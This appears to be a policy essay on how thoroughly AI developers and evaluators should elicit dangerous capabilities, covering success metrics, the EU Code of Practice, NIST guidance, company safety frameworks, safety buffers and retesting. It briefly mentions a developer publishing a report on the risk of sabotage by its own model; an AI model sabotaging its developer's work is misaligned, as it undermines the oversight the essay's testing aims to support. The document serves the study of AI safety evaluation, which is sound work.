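The same success rate can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. Take a model that succeeds on 2% of its attempts at some attack:

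| Attacker's situation | Relevant measure | Chance of success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tries, and a way to recognise success | pass@100 | 87 |
| One try that nobody can repeat | single-sample accuracy | 2 |
| Unlimited tries, but each failure has a 10% chance of ending the attack | success before detection | 17 |
| Many samples, and no way to check them | majority vote | near 0 if a wrong answer is clearly more common |

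Pass@k is a suitable measure for an attacker who looks for flaws in a copy of some software on their own computer, where a failed attempt uses up only tokens. The value of k should be the number of attempts the attacker could afford, which may be far more than the 10 or 12 evaluators have tended to use.

Single-sample accuracy fits an attack that gives itself away, for instance because the target will close the gap after the first attempt. Most attacks on a defended network probably fall somewhere between the two. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and each failure leads to detection with probability $d$, an attacker who keeps trying succeeds before detection with probability

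$$\frac{p}{p + d - pd}$$

With $p$ at 2% and $d$ at 10%, this is 17%. If half of all failures lead to detection, it falls to about 4%. Pass@100 would greatly overstate the danger here, and single-sample accuracy would understate it.

Majority-vote accuracy is a suitable measure of what a novice would get from a model when asking a factual question, as in OpenAI's biology tests. Software can't take a majority vote over long laboratory plans, so single-sample accuracy better indicates what a novice would get when asking for such a plan, unless someone with more expertise helps choose among several.

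Low single-sample accuracy is reassuring only if few people will attempt the attack. If 100 people each make one independent attempt with a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is again about 87%. A developer with hundreds of millions of users therefore needs to estimate how many of them would attempt the attack, even if each attempt is unlikely to succeed.

### What the EU requires

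The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has detailed terms on elicitation. Its Safety and Security chapter (reproduced in the online collection *AI Act Documents*) covers models that could cause large-scale harm, including through hacking or weapons. Signing the Code is voluntary, but it is one way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025).

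The Code requires a developer's elicitation to be at least state of the art. It must match what the misuse actors in each risk scenario could do and how customers will use the model, for example with the same tools. Evaluators must have enough compute for long runs, parallel attempts and reruns, and engineers to find the bugs and refusals that lower scores. Under the Code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most tests. Developers must tell the EU's AI Office how they elicited the model and include at least five random samples of its inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

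These terms deal directly with effort and budget but don't set a number of tokens or attempts, so much will depend on what the AI Office accepts as "adequate". The requirement to match misuse actors still constrains developers, because one that names a well-funded criminal group in its risk scenario can't easily defend a test with one prompt and one attempt.

The Code also allows a shortcut that could reintroduce under-elicitation. A developer can skip some steps, including outside testing, if a new model is similarly safe to one it has already assessed. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on a set of lightweight benchmarks. But on several benchmarks, newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones did, so two models with equal scores at a small budget may have very different scores at a large one. The Code requires a safety margin for measurement error in this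 comparison, which would have to be wide enough to cover that difference.

### Guidance for evaluators

In the United States, NIST's guidance on automated benchmark evaluations is voluntary. Its January draft covers how to choose benchmarks, run tests and report results. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on that draft with more detailed advice on elicitation.

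The network suggests dividing a benchmark into three sets: two to five items for exploring how the model behaves, 70 to 80% for tuning prompts and settings, and the remaining 20 to 30% for the final score. With 71 hacking tasks, the final score would come from only 14 to 21 of them, so each would be worth 5 to 7 percentage points. The network describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute size of a set usually matters more. Dangerous tasks are expensive to write, so evaluators may do better to tune on similar public tasks and save the private ones for the final test.

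The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also recommends choosing between pass@k, a vote and an average according to what the evaluator wants to measure, and recording whether the model's safeguards were on. Its guidance does not cover how to interpret results, and it leaves problems specific to testing agents to other documents. An evaluator who follows all of it will have a much better measurement, but will still have to argue separately that a low score means the model is safe.

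### What the companies promise

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets the EU Code and California's law on frontier AI. OpenAI treats a one-time elicitation as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use, but it also uses some evaluations to help rule out that a model has reached a danger threshold. A lower bound alone can't show that a model is below a threshold, so the two positions are consistent only if OpenAI leaves a margin between the measured score and the threshold. It promises "appropriate safety margins" without giving their size. In some cases, as with its 2025 agent, it has avoided relying on a low score by treating a model as over a threshold when it couldn't show otherwise.

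The company's older policy remains in force alongside this one. Under it, a model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the testing plan as a mix of cheap "scalable evaluations" and less frequent, more rigorous "deep dives". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also lists research categories, areas of possible danger where the company is still developing its elicitation techniques, so a low score in one of them is weak evidence by the company's own account.

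Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the attacker more specifically than the test. Its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Its threshold for new weapons concerns a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs. A model crosses the threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers for no more than about five times what they cost.

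From these descriptions, an evaluator can work out roughly how much skill and money to match. But Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the main text of the policy sets no minimum number of attempts or tokens. Instead, the company publishes its evidence and reasoning in a Risk Report every three to six months. Outside review is required only when a report covers a model over the AI research threshold and omits information that matters for judging the risk, or when the trust that helps oversee the company requests it.

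Anthropic's record shows why outside review is useful. Its log of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) includes an admission from October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, which was then almost three years old, or best-of-N, which means sampling several answers and keeping the best. Anthropic judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low and began to track such gaps. By February 2026, it had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the AI research threshold, but said it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that a model had reached the threshold, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

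The Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers had reported about their elicitation by November 2025 with the EU's terms, using Gemini 2.5 Pro as the example for Google DeepMind. The practices it recorded include flexible token limits in hacking tests and pass@5 in some tests of weapons knowledge. Such reports are useful evidence of what a developer did for one model, but they don't commit the developer to doing the same for the next.

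In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the risk-management group SaferAI, assessed the written frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the median was 18%. The median was 17% for analysing and evaluating risk, and 21% for treating risk, which includes comparing a model's results with thresholds set in advance. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54% overall.

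These averages cover much more than elicitation, so they are only indirect evidence of how well companies justify their testing effort. Stelling and colleagues scored what the documents promise, and a company may do more or less than that in practice. But every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most kept discretion over major decisions with phrases such as "as appropriate". Without a stated tolerance, an outsider can't work out whether 30 failed attempts are enough or 3,000 are needed. The assessment doesn't cover the new policies that Anthropic and OpenAI have published since.

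### Objections to heavy elicitation

A heavily elicited score can overstate how well a model performs in ordinary use. If a model solves a task once in 100 attempts with special tools and an answer key, an office worker who asks once will almost never see that success. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), written by Princeton researchers, also raises concerns about the gap between test scores and reliable performance, drawing on their findings about the reliability of AI agents.

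The objection is correct, and it is a reason to report two scores, one for determined attackers and one for ordinary users. The EU Code already requires developers to consider both misuse actors and expected use. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science defines elicitation as bringing out a level of performance relevant to the test's purpose, which need not be the maximum.

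Cost is a more serious problem. AISI's March hacking tests cost an average of $10 per attempt, so 3,000 attempts at one task would cost about $30,000. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, and 3,000 attempts at that price would cost about $500,000. A frontier developer could pay that for a few important tasks, but most outside evaluators couldn't. The network leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice and which checks an evaluator with little money should prioritize.

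Much of the expense is avoidable, because heavy elicitation is necessary only when a model fails. If a model passes a well-designed dangerous task with a simple prompt and a small budget, the evaluator can stop there. A developer can also skip heavy elicitation and apply the safeguards that the higher capability would require, as OpenAI has done when it couldn't rule out that a model had reached a threshold. Only developers who want to use a low score to justify weaker safeguards then have to pay the full cost, which seems fair.

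Elicitation can also distort comparisons between models if testers put more work into one than another, as happened with Gemini Ultra and GPT-4. The network addresses this by separating how answers are produced from how they are graded. Evaluators should grade every model in the same way, but they may adapt prompts and settings to each model when measuring its best performance. To keep such a comparison fair, they can fix the effort instead of the prompt, for instance by giving each model the same token budget and number of days of tuning. A ranking for customers may still need identical prompts, but those results shouldn't then be used as evidence that the lowest-ranked model is safe.

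### Buffers, curves, budgets and retesting

A safety buffer is a gap that the developer keeps between the measured score and the level it considers dangerous. The Code requires such a margin, and lists under-elicitation, later improvements in capability and the accuracy of similar past assessments among the things it must take into account. It gives no formula. A capability curve offers a rough way to calculate one. If a model scores $s$ with a test budget $B$, gains $g$ points per tenfold increase in compute, and could gain another $e$ points from better prompts and tools, then an attacker with budget $B'$ might reach

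$$s + g \log_{10}(B'/B) + e$$

Suppose the danger level is 50% and a model scores 30% with 10 million tokens, with its score still rising by 8 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. An attacker who can afford 100 million tokens would reach 38%. If the price of tokens falls tenfold over the next year, the same money would buy a billion tokens and a score of 46%. Better tools could add another 8 points, which is what METR gained from its work on GPT-4's agent program, and raise the score to 54%. A model that first scored 20 points below the danger level would then have passed it within a year, without any further training.

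The calculation assumes that the curve keeps its slope far beyond the tested range, and many curves flatten. But developers who choose a buffer without a curve have even less evidence for their choice. Anthropic's early policy included a sixfold buffer for scaling, to leave room for more capable models between tests. In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that its evaluations in one area were not designed to establish that buffer and that its techniques couldn't predict buffers with confidence. It relied on rough predictions instead and thought the risk was minimal, because capabilities were then improving smoothly with scale.

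Evaluators need a smaller buffer when they match the test budget to likely attackers, because they have less to extrapolate. For the theft of model weights, the Code describes an outside attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. It doesn't apply this description to misuse, but the figures give a sense of scale. Even if a euro were worth only a dollar, €1 million would pay for nearly 6,000 runs at the Zero Energy price. An evaluator can't make 30 times that many attempts. Evaluators can easily match the budget of a novice with a monthly subscription, and a direct test can then answer most of the question. For a well-funded group, they will have to combine a smaller test with a curve, a buffer and some measure of partial progress.

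Retesting accounts for changes that nobody can forecast. Redwood Research argues that no team can come up with everything the research community will invent, but that a developer can test against present conditions and repeat the test as methods improve. The EU Code requires a developer to update its report if it has reason to think its case for safety no longer holds, for example because the model has gained tools or inference compute, or because evaluation methods have improved. For the developer's most capable models, the Code generally requires an update at least every six months.

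Falling prices are another reason to retest a model, and a fixed schedule may be a poor guide to when to do it. Anthropic's threshold for automated research, for example, is met only if a model can replace the research staff at no more than five times their cost. A model that could do so at ten times their cost doesn't meet the threshold today, but it would if the price of running it halved. A developer could set in advance a price at which it will repeat the test, just as it sets a date.

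Testing more often can also make the tests worse. In 2024 Anthropic finished one round of evaluations three days late because its teams were still improving their elicitation, and it then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work. OpenAI's mix of frequent, less thorough tests and occasional thorough ones is a reasonable compromise if a rising score on the frequent tests triggers a thorough one early.

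Retesting protects people only if the developer can still add safeguards or withdraw the model, which it can't do once it has published the weights. The buffer for an open-weight model therefore has to cover every improvement in prompts, tools and fine-tuning, and every drop in price, for as long as people keep copies. Nobody has a reliable way to estimate how large that buffer should be.
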